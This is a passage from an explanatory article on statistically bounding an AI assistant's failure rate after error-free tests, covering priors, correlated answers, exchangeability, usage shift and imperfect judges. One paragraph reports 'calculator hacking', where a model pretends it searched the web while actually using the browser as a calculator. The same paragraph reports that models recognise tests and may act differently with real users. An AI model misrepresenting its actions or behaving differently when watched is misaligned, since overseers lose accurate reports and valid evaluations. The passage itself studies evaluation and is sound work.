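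Winkler and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that people should give up noninformative priors when no failures are seen. They varied a from near 0 to 1 in Beta(a, a) priors for the contrast agent with no serious reactions in 167 patients. The 95% upper limit rose from almost zero to 1.8%, and they argue that an analysis whose result varies this much cannot be called objective. These priors are also unrealistic because they are symmetric, which puts half their probability on rates above 50%. Nobody thinks that a new contrast agent has an even chance of harming most patients, or that a commercial assistant has an even chance of getting most answers wrong.

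They recommend asking what people knew beforehand. For the new agent, they set the prior mean to 0.15%, the known risk of the old agent, and assumed a 95% chance that the risk was below five times that. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both judgements. After 167 patients without a reaction, the predictive probability of a reaction in the next patient is 0.022%, and the upper limit on the risk is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three.

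That example also shows that an informative prior can imply more than the judgements used to build it. If the risk were the same as the old agent's, 167 patients without a reaction would be unsurprising, yet the estimate falls to about a seventh of its starting value because a is so small. Before any data come in, Beta(0.042, 27.96) puts a probability of about two thirds on a risk below one in a million. A doctor who made the two judgements behind this prior might not agree with that probability.

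Jovanovic and Levy's version of the rule of three is more cautious. It keeps a at 1 and lets only b grow with prior knowledge, which gives an upper limit of about 3/(n + b). Winkler and colleagues object that fixing a at 1 is arbitrary, and that priors with a = 1 and a = 1/2 can give very different results even when they have the same average. Tuyl and colleagues still prefer the uniform prior among the noninformative ones, partly because it gives sensible limits for the number of future failures.

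Suppose the company knows that the previous version of its assistant failed on 1 query in 200. It could use a Beta(1, 199) prior, which has that average but only the weight of 200 trials. The 300 correct answers would then give a predictive failure probability of 1/500, or 0.2%, and an upper limit of 0.6%. These figures are lower than the uniform prior's because the old version's record counts as evidence about the new one. If the update greatly changed the assistant's behaviour, that record should count for less.

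### Giving "never fails" a chance

Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next m answers are all correct shrinks towards zero as m grows. The probability that the assistant never fails is therefore zero, both before the test and after any number of correct answers. The same is true for any beta prior with a and b above zero, because the prior is continuous and any single failure rate, including p = 0, has probability zero.

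People have long objected that Laplace's rule gives too little confidence in general laws. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes the response of Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England. De Morgan calculated in 1847 that if 100 cases have all gone one way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest going the same way. He accepted the calculation but thought that people usually have other grounds for believing in general laws. Jeffreys wrote that the rule's low confidence "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, but Laplace's rule still gives it no chance of being true in general.

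Laplace did not think his rule applied to the sunrise for anyone who understood what causes the days and saw that nothing could presently stop them. He added that the odds of another sunrise were incomparably greater for such a person.

In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a prior that allows for a perfect record. Half of its probability sits in a lump on "never fails", and the other half is uniform over all failure rates. A perfect system is certain to produce 300 correct answers, while the average chance of such a run under the uniform half is 1/301. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the assistant never fails is now

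(1/2)/(1/2 + 1/2 × 1/301) = 301/302, or 99.7%.

Answer 301 can be wrong only if the assistant is not perfect, which has probability 1/302. Given that, it fails with probability 1/302 by Laplace's rule, so the overall probability of a wrong answer is 1 in 91,204. The chance that the next 300 answers are all correct rises from 50% to 99.8%.

*Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes how Jeffreys likewise set aside part of the prior, but for both extremes. With a quarter of the prior on "never fails", a quarter on "always fails" and half uniform, the probability that the next answer is wrong after 300 correct answers is about 1 in 46,000.

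If the lump has probability c, the predictive failure probability is

(1 − c)/((n + 2)(n × c + 1)).

Haldane's own version had 1 in place of 1 − c in the numerator, presumably a misprint, which Wagenmakers and colleagues corrected. For the assistant's 300 answers, the formula gives:

| Probability of "never fails" before the test | Probability of "never fails" after it | Predictive failure probability |
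|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 302 |
| 0.1% | 23% | 1 in 393 |
| 1% | 75% | 1 in 1,220 |
| 10% | 97% | 1 in 10,400 |
| 50% | 99.7% | 1 in 91,200 |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the 300-fold difference between the top and the bottom comes from the prior alone. A single error would eliminate that difference. If answer 301 were wrong, "never fails" would be ruled out, and the predictive failure probability under the prior that included it would jump from 1 in 91,200 to 2/303, or 0.66%. Under a plain uniform prior, the probability would rise only from 0.33% to the same 0.66%.

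The part of the prior that covers nonzero failure rates matters as much as the lump at zero. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) treats a program as either perfect or faulty, with a known probability that a faulty one fails each test. Suppose an assistant either never fails or fails on average once in 1,000 queries, with equal prior probabilities. An assistant that fails at that rate gets through 300 queries without an error 74% of the time. An error-free run of that length therefore raises the probability of "never fails" only from 50% to 57%. The probability of failure on the next query is then about 1 in 2,350, compared with Haldane's 1 in 91,200.

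Haldane's prior gives such a favourable result because its uniform half puts nine tenths of its probability on failure rates above 10%. A run of 300 correct answers rules those rates out almost completely, so most of the remaining probability is on a failure rate of zero. A faulty program that seldom fails is much harder to rule out. Bertolino and Strigini describe a program with a 10% prior probability of being perfect, whose faults, if it has any, cause failures in at most about 1 run in 10,000. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the probability that it is perfect is still around 10%.

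### Can a model that samples its words be perfect?

The standard formula for a language model's next-token probabilities never gives exactly zero. Unless the settings remove unlikely tokens, there is always some chance of a wrong answer, so the failure rate cannot be exactly zero. Bertolino and Strigini apply an equally strict standard to programs whose results can differ between runs on the same input, counting them as correct on that input only if they are right every time.

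This rules out a lump at exactly zero for most language models, but a lump close to zero gives nearly the same prediction for the next answer. If half the prior is on a failure rate of one in a million and the other half is uniform, the predictive failure probability after 300 correct answers is 1 in 83,600, close to Haldane's figure. The two priors give very different predictions only over long runs. The chance that the next million answers are all correct is 99.7% with the lump at zero and 37% with the lump at one in a million.

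Sampling is a smaller problem than choosing the prior probability that a program is perfect. Bertolino and Strigini suggest basing this probability on experience with comparable software and on checks such as formal proofs and inspections. In their example, 200 of 10,000 programs are perfect. If each faulty program has a 5% chance of passing a series of tests, about 490 faulty programs will pass, as will the 200 perfect ones. A program that passes then has a 29% chance of being perfect, even though the test gives "95% confidence" that it is.

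For a general-purpose assistant, we lack the evidence to justify a prior with a large lump near a failure rate of zero. No one has a complete specification against which to prove the assistant correct, or a record showing that half of comparable assistants failed less than once in a million queries. A large lump is easier to justify for a narrow task in which ordinary code checks every answer and blocks the wrong ones. Engineers can inspect that code, and experience with similar code is a reasonable basis for a prior.

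### Using a range of priors

When the result depends so heavily on the prior, a tester can calculate it for a set of plausible priors and report the lowest and highest values. For the assistant, if a is between 1/2 and 2 and b is between 1 and 18, the predictive failure probability is between 0.16% and 0.66%, and the chance that the next 300 answers are all correct is between 25% and 72%.

HIP-LLM, a 2025 framework by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, uses beta priors in a more elaborate way to estimate the reliability of language models. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure, the same quantity that Laplace's formula gives for the next m answers. It groups tasks into subdomains, such as basic Python problems, and subdomains into domains, such as coding. Subdomains in the same domain share a beta prior, so results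 on one affect the estimate for another. The average and strength of that prior are also uncertain, and the assessor gives ranges for the numbers that describe them.

For example, suppose an assessor thinks that a model gets 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks right. HIP-LLM turns this belief into a set of beta priors for the average success rate, with a between 8 and 18 and b between 2 and 4. (Here a counts successes, because the framework works with success rates.) The prior means 8/(8 + 2) and 18/(18 + 2) match the assessor's 80% and 90%. But the ranges also allow a mean of 8/(8 + 4), or 67%, which the assessor had not considered likely, so a range of priors needs checking just as a single prior does.

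Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested the framework on four models and four benchmarks, two for coding and two for reading comprehension. The expected probability that a model would get the next task right was between about 80% and 87%, and the chance of an error-free run fell steeply with its length. The gap between the lower and upper estimates was narrow for one task, widened over the next few and then closed again, because the chance of a long error-free run was near zero under every prior in the set.

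They also simulated a system with a known success rate of 58.6% and tested it on 1,900 tasks. The median estimates from their set of priors ran from 57.1% to 57.5%, and a single uniform prior gave 57.3%. With hundreds of failures in the data, the choice of prior made almost no difference. The true value was outside the range of medians because that range reflects only the differences between the priors and does not allow for an unlucky sample or a wrong estimate of usage. The uniform prior's 90% interval, from 55.5% to 59.2%, included the true value. An error-free run is harder for the method than any of these experiments because all the failures in the calculation come from the priors. For the assistant, the highest predictive failure probability in the range is about four times the lowest.

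## When the trials are not independent

The 0.99% upper bound and Laplace's 1 in 302 both assume that a system with failure rate p has probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰ of getting 300 answers in a row right. That formula holds only if the trials are independent given p, meaning that for someone who already knows p, learning one outcome doesn't change the probability of another.

Dependence between trials makes the bound too low only if a system with failure rate p has an error-free run of n answers with probability greater than (1 − p)ⁿ, because then too many bad systems pass. If the probability is lower than that, the bound still holds but is higher than necessary.

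### Differences in difficulty do no harm

If each query is drawn independently at random from actual use, some queries can be harder than others without affecting the bound, because every trial has the same chance of failure. An assistant that fails on 10% of one kind of query, which makes up a tenth of its traffic, and never on any other kind has a 4.9% chance of answering 300 fresh queries without error. That is the same chance as if every query had a 1% chance of failure.

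The bound also holds if the tester sets the mix of queries in advance. With 30 queries of each of the ten equally common kinds, the run is error-free only if the assistant gets all 30 hard queries right, which has probability 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%. In general, if independent trials have different failure probabilities, the chance that they all succeed is never higher than if each had the average failure probability.

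Assuming independence is also safe when queries are drawn from a finite log without repeats. Suppose the assistant would get ten of a log's 1,000 past queries wrong. A random sample of 300 would miss all ten 2.8% of the time. The draws are dependent, since each wrong answer found leaves fewer to find, but this makes an error-free run less likely than it would be with independent draws.

### The same prompts asked many times

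If the 300 answers come from only 30 prompts, drawn at random from real use and asked ten times each, the assistant above has a 13% chance of an error-free run instead of 4.9%. Its rival, which always fails on 1% of queries and never on the rest, has a 74% chance, because its run is error-free whenever the 30 prompts don't include one it fails on.

The difference between the two systems comes from r, the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. It equals the share of the total variance, p(1 − p), that comes from differences between prompts. For the assistant, r is 0.0009/0.0099, or 0.09, and for the rival it is 1. The variances that Sediqin and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6 imply an r of about 0.78.

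A beta-binomial model turns this correlation into a bound. Each prompt has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution with average p and with

a = p(1 − r)/r and b = (1 − p)(1 − r)/r.

Here the beta distribution describes how prompts differ from one another, whereas a beta prior describes what the tester believes about p. At r = 0.5 the formulas reduce to a = p and b = 1 − p, and the chance that one prompt gets ten correct answers is

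(1 − p) × (1 − p/2) × (1 − p/3) × … × (1 − p/10).

The first answer to a prompt fails with probability p. If it is right, the second fails with probability p/2, and if the first nine are right, the tenth fails with probability p/10. Each repeat is weaker evidence than the one before, and ten correct answers to one prompt give about as much evidence as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.9 fresh queries. All ten are right with probability (1 − p)(1 − p/2)…(1 − p/10). For 30 prompts asked ten times each, raising this product to the 30th power and setting it equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of 3.4%, compared with 0.99% for 300 different prompts.

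A simpler method is to calculate an effective number of trials, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information:

n/(1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of answers per prompt. The denominator is called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) traces to Kish's work on survey sampling. Putting the effective number into the usual formula for the bound gives the third column.

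| Correlation between answers to one prompt (r) | Effective number of trials | Bound from the effective number | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.25 | 92 | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 0.9 | 33 | 8.7% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The last row covers deterministic output, where the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The nine repeats then add no information, so the bound is the same as for 30 trials.

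The two methods disagree in between because the design effect corrects the variance of the failure count, not the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls substituting the effective number a "first-order heuristic" and prefers the beta-binomial model. But that model also assumes that failure rates across prompts follow a beta distribution. At r = 0.5, the bound would be 5.0% if one prompt in ten failed about half the time and the others never did, but 1.8% if about 1% of prompts always failed and the rest failed about 0.9% of the time.

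The shape of the distribution of failure rates across prompts matters even more with many repeats. As m grows, the effective number of trials per prompt approaches a ceiling of 1/r. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times each. For the model with the least correlated ratings, ten ratings were equivalent to 1.81 independent ones, twenty would be equivalent to 1.89, and the ceiling is 1.99. If the assistant's tester asked each of the 30 prompts 100 times, the effective number of trials would rise only from 55 to 59, and the bound would fall from 5.3% to 4.9%. The beta-binomial bound would fall from 3.4% to 1.9%, because that model assumes that many unreliable prompts fail only occasionally, and a hundred repeats would expose most of them.

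An error-free run also gives the tester no way to estimate r, because without failures there is no variation to divide between prompts and answers. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how related answers deviate together from the average score, but this is also zero when every answer is right. The tester has to get r from other evidence, such as earlier tests in which the model failed. Without such evidence, the safe choice is to count each prompt once. The resulting 9.5% is valid for any r and any shape, because ten answers to a prompt cannot all be correct more often than a single answer is.

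Prompts can also be related without being identical. Kaur points out that benchmark authors often generate their questions from a modest number of templates. If the 300 questions came from 12 templates, 25 from each, with a correlation of 0.1 within a template, the effective number would be 88 and the bound 3.3%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as a single unit. Treating the rows of one of its datasets as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. Kaur also counts a hundred attacks on a model by one expert as a single trial if the expert chooses each attack based on the last reply.

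Corrections of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 answers by asking 120 prompts 20 times each. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the full set was worth 407 independent answers. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval, including Clopper–Pearson, in simulations with related questions. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups of related questions had the right coverage at every sample size.

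It also helps to state whether prompts or answers were counted. Kaur's example is the report on Anthropic's Claude 2 model, which gives four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that cause trouble, but not the share of answers that are harmful. After an error-free run both counts are zero, and if the run had ten answers for each of 30 prompts, 0 out of 30 is a safer description than 0 out of 300.

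### Failures that come in bursts

Different prompts can still produce dependent outcomes if one failure makes the next more likely. If an assistant answers all its queries in one long session, it rereads any earlier mistake before each later answer, which may cause further mistakes. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list similar causes in other systems, such as a first failure that corrupts a program's internal state, or an aircraft flying into worsening weather. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, complained that much of the literature on software reliability did not seriously address the problem.

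The statistician Klotz proposed a simple model of such bursts in the early 1970s. It is a two-state Markov chain, as Devore (1976), in *A Note on the Estimation of Parameters in a Bernoulli Model*, describes it, which means that the chance of failure on each trial depends only on whether the previous one failed. It has two parameters:

- p, the failure rate
- λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure

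The chance of failure after a success, q, follows from these, because the overall failure rate has to be p on every trial. A trial can fail after a failure or after a success, so p = pλ + (1 − p)q, which gives

q = (1 − λ)p/(1 − p).

An error-free run of n trials needs a success on the first trial and then n − 1 successes that each follow a success, so its probability is

(1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ = p, a failure doesn't change the chance that the next trial fails, so q also equals p and the formula becomes (1 − p)ⁿ. If λ is larger than p, failures cluster.

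If a system fails on 1% of trials and each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another, its failures come in bursts that average ten trials, and a burst starts about once in 1,000 trials. The system has a 73% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure.

| Probability that a failure is followed by another (λ) | Chance that a system with p = 1% passes 300 trials | 95% upper bound after 300 correct answers |
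|---|---|---|
| Equal to p (independent) | 4.9% | 0.99% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 1.9% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 8.8% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 45% |
| 1 | 99% | 95% |

More trials help as long as λ is below 1. At λ = 0.9, the 1% system's chance of passing would fall back to 4.8% with ten times as many trials. But at λ = 1, every trial repeats the first outcome, so the chance of an error-free run is 1 − p for any n, and 300 trials are worth no more than one.

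A tester can guard against some bursts of failures by starting each query in a fresh session and spreading the test over time. But if users hold long sessions, a test in fresh sessions does not reproduce the conditions they experience.

### When more correct answers reduce confidence

A tester will rarely know λ, and might think the trials are probably independent without being sure. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) work out how that doubt affects a Bayesian assessment.

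Salako and Zhao's target is a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, which assessors had used for a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They consider three assessors, whose priors are Beta(2, 20000), Beta(1, 10000) and Beta(0.1, 1000). All three priors average 1 in 10,000, but the probability that the target is met is 60% under the first, 63% under the second and 83% under the third. Each assessor also puts a 5% probability on positive dependence, where failures cluster, and 5% on negative dependence, where a failure makes another less likely. They specify nothing more about the form of the dependence. Salako and Zhao search all the joint priors for p and λ that fit these beliefs and report the one that leaves the least confidence (posterior probability) that the target is met after an error-free run.

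If the assessor is sure that the trials are independent, confidence grows towards certainty as correct answers accumulate. If the assessor has some doubt, confidence at first follows nearly the same path, then grows more slowly, peaks and falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that this fall always happens eventually if the assessor gives positive dependence any probability above zero.

A simplified version with three possibilities shows why. Suppose that, before the test, a tester believes that:

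- with probability 75%, the assistant fails once in 100,000 queries, independently
- with probability 20%, it fails slightly more than once in 10,000 queries, independently
- with probability 5%, it also fails slightly more than once in 10,000 queries, but λ = 1, so that all trials have the same outcome

Only the first of these meets the target. The table compares this tester with one who moves the last 5% to the second possibility and so is certain that the trials are independent.

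| Correct answers in a row | Confidence in the target with 5% doubt about independence | Confidence with no doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 300 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 88% |
| 35,000 | 90% | 98.6% |
| 100,000 | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 300,000 | 43% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | over 99.9% |

The early correct answers mostly count against the second possibility, so confidence rises. But after a million correct answers, a system that fails once in 100,000 queries also becomes an unlikely explanation, since it would answer that many without an error only about once in 22,000 attempts. The system with λ = 1 would do so 99.99% of the time. As the run gets longer, the explanation that predicts an error-free run of any length becomes the most probable.

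No assistant repeats its first outcome forever, but Salako and Zhao use this extreme case to represent problems in the test itself, such as queries that are all easy or a judge that doesn't notice failures. With either problem, an unreliable system could still have an error-free record. More trials of the same kind cannot rule out these problems, but other evidence can. For example, a tester could include known wrong answers to see whether the judge catches them.

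The construction shows how far confidence could fall under beliefs that the assessor has not excluded. It does not show that every sensible assessor should lose confidence, because the worst-case prior puts all the positive dependence on systems that miss the target. If the tester in the table instead thought that systems with λ = 1 were as likely as any others to meet the target, the 5% would split 75 to 25 between systems that meet it and systems that miss it, and confidence would rise and then return to 75%. That would be reasonable, because a test whose outcomes must all be the same gives almost no evidence about a low failure rate.

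Confidence also doesn't collapse if the system might never fail. In Salako and Zhao's 2023 paper, an assessor is 70% confident that a nuclear protection system has no faults. With a 5% probability of positive dependence, confidence in the target would rise to about 93% and stay there, because an endless error-free run is as likely if the system is perfect as it is if λ = 1. This argument is hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because we have little reason to think it is perfect.

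If the assessor rules out a failure rate of zero, a very small doubt about independence can have a large effect. The 2023 paper gives an example with 100,000 tests and no failures. Assuming independence, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 21,000. If the assessor gives positive dependence a probability of just 0.35%, they can be 99% confident only that the failure rate is below 1 in 10.

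Surprisingly, a few failures can help build confidence. If λ = 1, all trials must have the same outcome, so a single failure among successes rules it out. In an example with self-driving cars, Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then approach certainty as further miles pass without a failure, though each failure greatly increases the miles required. The belief in negative dependence makes almost no difference when there are no failures, because a system whose failures are spread out evenly is unlikely to have a long error-free run.

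The Klotz model covers only some forms of dependence. Its parameters are fixed, so it can't represent an update that changes the failure rate, or failures that recur at certain times of day. Salako and Zhao suggest that anyone who doubts the Klotz model should repeat the analysis with a slightly more general model.

### A limit that needs only exchangeability

Some conclusions hold under a weaker condition than independence, called exchangeability. Trials are exchangeable if any sequence of right and wrong answers is as probable as the same answers in any other order. Independent trials with the same failure rate are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives draws without replacement from a finite set as another standard example. Trials whose failures come in bursts are not exchangeable, because two failures in a row are more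 probable than two far apart.

Let the 300 test answers and answer 301 be exchangeable, and consider the event that exactly one of the 301 is wrong. The wrong one could be the first, the second or any other, up to the last. These 301 possibilities exclude one another and, by exchangeability, have equal probabilities. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so each is at most 1/301. The last of them is 300 correct answers followed by a failure. In general,

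P(n successes, then a failure) ≤ 1/(n + 1).

If every ordering of the same results is equally likely, the probability that the assistant gives 300 correct answers and then fails on the next question is at most 1/301, or about 0.33%. This bound requires no prior and no value of p. By the same argument, the probability of 300 correct answers followed by at least one failure in the next 300 is at most one half.

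The limit of 1/301 is close to Laplace's 1 in 302, but it applies to a different probability. Laplace's figure is the probability that the next answer is wrong, given that the first 300 were correct. The 1/301 is a limit on the joint probability, assessed before the test starts, that all 300 answers will be correct and the next one wrong. A poor system usually fails during the test, so this event does not occur.

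The probability of getting a clean run and then a failure can be far lower than the probability of a failure once a clean run has occurred. Suppose a pool holds 301 queries, the assistant gets exactly one wrong, and the tester works through them in random order. The probability that the wrong one comes last is 1/301, as the limit allows. But if the first 300 answers are correct, answer 301 is certain to be wrong. A less contrived example is a system that fails independently on 2% of queries. It gives 300 correct answers and then a failure only about once in 21,000 attempts, but after 300 correct answers its chance of failing next is still 2%.

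A company that releases an assistant only after 300 correct answers can expect at most one test in 301 to end in a release followed immediately by a failure. The proportion of releases followed immediately by a failure may be higher, because the one-in-301 limit also counts tests that ended in rejection. To forecast the chance that a released assistant gets its next answer wrong, the company would have to divide the probability of an error-free run followed by a failure by the probability of an error-free run. *Exchangeable Testing Against an Unknown Benchmark* (2026) writes this forecast as a ratio of two averages over the prior, so it depends on the prior.

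Exchangeability is weaker than independence given p only when the number of trials is limited. De Finetti's theorem shows that an exchangeable sequence that could continue indefinitely behaves like independent trials with a failure rate drawn from some prior. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2025) shows how the two assumptions differ at a fixed length. A random shuffle of 500 heads and 500 tails is exchangeable, but 1,000 independent tosses would produce exactly 500 heads at most about 2.5% of the time, whatever the coin's bias. For the assistant, if the queries could continue indefinitely, the largest possible probability of 300 correct answers followed by a failure drops from 1 in 301 to about 1 in 817, the value of p(1 − p)³⁰⁰ at p = 1/301.

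Shuffling the 300 test answers isn't enough to guarantee that the probability of an error-free run followed by a failure is at most 1/301, or 0.33%, because the next answer has to be part of the shuffle too. Suppose the test asks 30 prompts ten times each, the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the next user brings a new prompt. If the failure rate is 1 in 31 prompts, the probability of 300 correct answers followed by a failure is 1.2%, more than three times that limit. The exchangeable units are the 31 prompts, so the correct limit is 1/31, or 3.2%.

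## When the tested queries differ from actual use

The assistant's 0.99% upper bound applies to the failure rate in the test. It also applies to the failure rate in actual use only if the tester drew the queries from the usage distribution, the judge caught every wrong answer, nobody chose the run for being error-free, and the company still serves the same system. If one of these conditions fails, the tester can usually still calculate a bound, but it will be higher.

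### Queries that are commoner in use than in the test

Suppose that kind i makes up a share tᵢ of the test queries and uᵢ of the queries in use, and that the assistant fails on a share qᵢ of them. The failure rate in use is the sum of uᵢqᵢ over all kinds, which is the same as the sum of (uᵢ/tᵢ) × tᵢqᵢ. If no kind is more than W times as common in use as in the test, every ratio uᵢ/tᵢ is at most W, so

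failure rate in use ≤ W × failure rate in the test.

After n correct answers and no errors, the upper bound on the failure rate in actual use is about 3W/n, where W is the largest factor by which any kind of query is more common in use than in the test. If the assistant answered all 300 test queries correctly and no kind of query is more than twice as common in use as in the test, the bound is about 2%.

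This allows for the worst case, in which every failure falls on the kind of query that grew most. That can happen if the assistant fails on only one kind of query, and that kind grows from a tenth of its traffic to half. W is then 5, and the failure rate rises fivefold, for example from 1% to 5%.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2016) gives the same rule for tests in which the tester decides beforehand how many queries of each kind to include. Bishop and Povyakalo interpret the rule as a loss of relevant trials. With W = 5, only 60 of the assistant's 300 answers count, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/60, or 5%.

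The worked example has 3,000 error-free tests spread over five classes of event, with only six tests of the rarest class. If actual use has the same mix of classes as the tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of use instead of 0.2%, it is 51 times as common in use as in the tests (W = 51), and the bound rises to 5.1%. A more exact calculation gives 4.0%, because the rule of three overstates the bound for a class with six tests. Extra tests can limit this increase. With 300 more error-free tests of the rarest class, a shift of ten percentage points towards any one class would raise the bound at most 2.3-fold, instead of 40-fold. With 300 more error-free tests of every class, the 0.1% bound would still hold after any such shift.

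The tester knows the mix of queries in the test but has to estimate the mix in use. The category labels also have to mean the same thing in both. If the "coding" queries in the test are short exercises and users send whole projects, the bound would be wrong even if coding had the same share in both. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that, for this reason, benchmarks cannot establish reliability, and their framework weights each domain and subdomain by its share of use.

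*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests re-weighting existing test results, class by class, to match a model of actual use. This corrects the estimated failure rate when the test contains failures, but it does less for an error-free run. Every class then has an observed failure rate of zero, so the estimate stays at zero whatever the weights, and only the upper bound on the failure rate changes.

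OpenAI has measured how well past traffic predicts later failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies to forecast the new model's failure rate after release. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The change in conversations between the two models would by itself have made the worst of these forecasts wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Across three releases, forecasts from public chats collected in 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic.

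But one forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues expected 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the test environment and the live product. No value of W corrects for that, because the inequality assumes that each kind of query fails as often in the test as in use. The inference is also weaker if a model can recognise a test, since it may then behave differently with real users. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

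### Queries that the test left out

If users send a kind of query that the tester could not have drawn, W is infinite and the inequality gives no bound. The tester can still assume the worst, that the assistant always fails on the missing queries. If they make up a share g of use, then

failure rate in use ≤ g + (1 − g) × 3/n.

For g = 5%, the assistant's bound rises from 1% to about 6%, or from 9,900 to 59,000 failures per million queries. A longer run of the same kind hardly helps, because even 300,000 correct answers would leave the bound just above 5%.

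Adding a few queries of a kind missing from the test can greatly lower the bound on the failure rate. Suppose the original 300 queries included none with attached files, which make up 5% of use. If the tester draws 16 such queries at random from actual use and the assistant answers them all correctly, the test has 316 queries in nearly the same proportions as use, and the bound falls from 6% to 0.94%. One wrong answer among the 16 would end the error-free run, but the tester would then know to look for more errors in queries with attached files.

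This correction is only for queries that the tester's method excludes. Williams and colleagues, for example, left out conversations with file attachments, business accounts and employee traffic, and they describe their results as most representative of the remaining traffic. The 0.99% bound already allows for queries that are missing only by chance, because the tester could have drawn them. If one query in 1,000 involves Welsh poetry, a random sample of 300 will contain none about 74% of the time.

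### Failures that the judge misses

If the judge catches a share s of wrong answers, a trial produces a recorded failure with probability s × p, where p is the true failure rate. The error-free run limits s × p to 0.99%, so the bound on p is

3/(s × n).

A judge that catches three in four failures raises the upper bound on the assistant's failure rate to 1.3%, and one that catches half raises it to 2%. Judges tend to miss failures more often than they reject correct answers. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60% to 65% of the mistakes made by the three best small models it tested as judges were accepting a wrong answer.

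An error-free run has no recorded failures from which to estimate s, the share of wrong answers the judge catches. The tester has to use wrong answers from elsewhere, such as planted ones or another model's, and these may be easier to spot than the assistant's own. The estimate of s is also uncertain. Suppose the judge catches 15 of 20 planted errors. To keep 95% confidence overall, the tester can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each of the two measurements. The judge could then be catching as few as 51% of errors, and the rate of recorded failures could be as high as 1.22%. Dividing 1.22% by 51% gives an upper bound of 2.4% on the failure rate.

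Human labels can be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if a tester treats them as the truth, s measures how often the judge agrees with the human. When both miss the same errors, s is too high. The paper gives a correction, but it requires known human error rates and assumes that the human and the judge err independently given the true answer.

The judge may also flag correct answers. The tester can safely ignore this possibility after an error-free run, since false alarms only make such a run less likely. They matter once the judge flags anything, which it nearly always will over thousands of answers.

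Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a test for this situation. People label a small sample of answers, and comparing their labels with the judge's gives estimates of s and of f, the share of correct answers that the judge flags. If the highest acceptable failure rate is α, a model at that limit would have a share

f + (s − f) × α

of its answers flagged. The judge then marks a large sample, and the model passes if the flagged share is below this threshold by a margin. The margin allows for chance in the large sample and for errors in the estimates of s and f. With large enough samples, a model whose failure rate is above α passes about 5% of the time at most.

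In experiments by Feng and colleagues, their method was often less likely to reject an acceptable model than a test that used only the human labels, provided that the judge was good. But their simulations used an acceptable failure rate of 25%. At 1%, false alarms can outweigh real errors. Suppose the judge catches 75% of errors and flags 2% of correct answers, and the tester estimates these rates from 20 wrong and 300 correct human-checked answers. The judge would flag 2.7% of answers from a model that fails 1% of the time and 2% from a perfect one. If the judge marks 10,000 answers, the margin for sampling error means that a model passes only if the judge flags less than about 1.4% of them, so even a perfect model would usually fail. If the 300 correct answers were an error-free run by the assistant, the human labels alone would give an upper bound of 0.99% on its failure rate, and the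 judge would add nothing. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be imprecise when failures are rare, and suggest using Clopper–Pearson bounds then.

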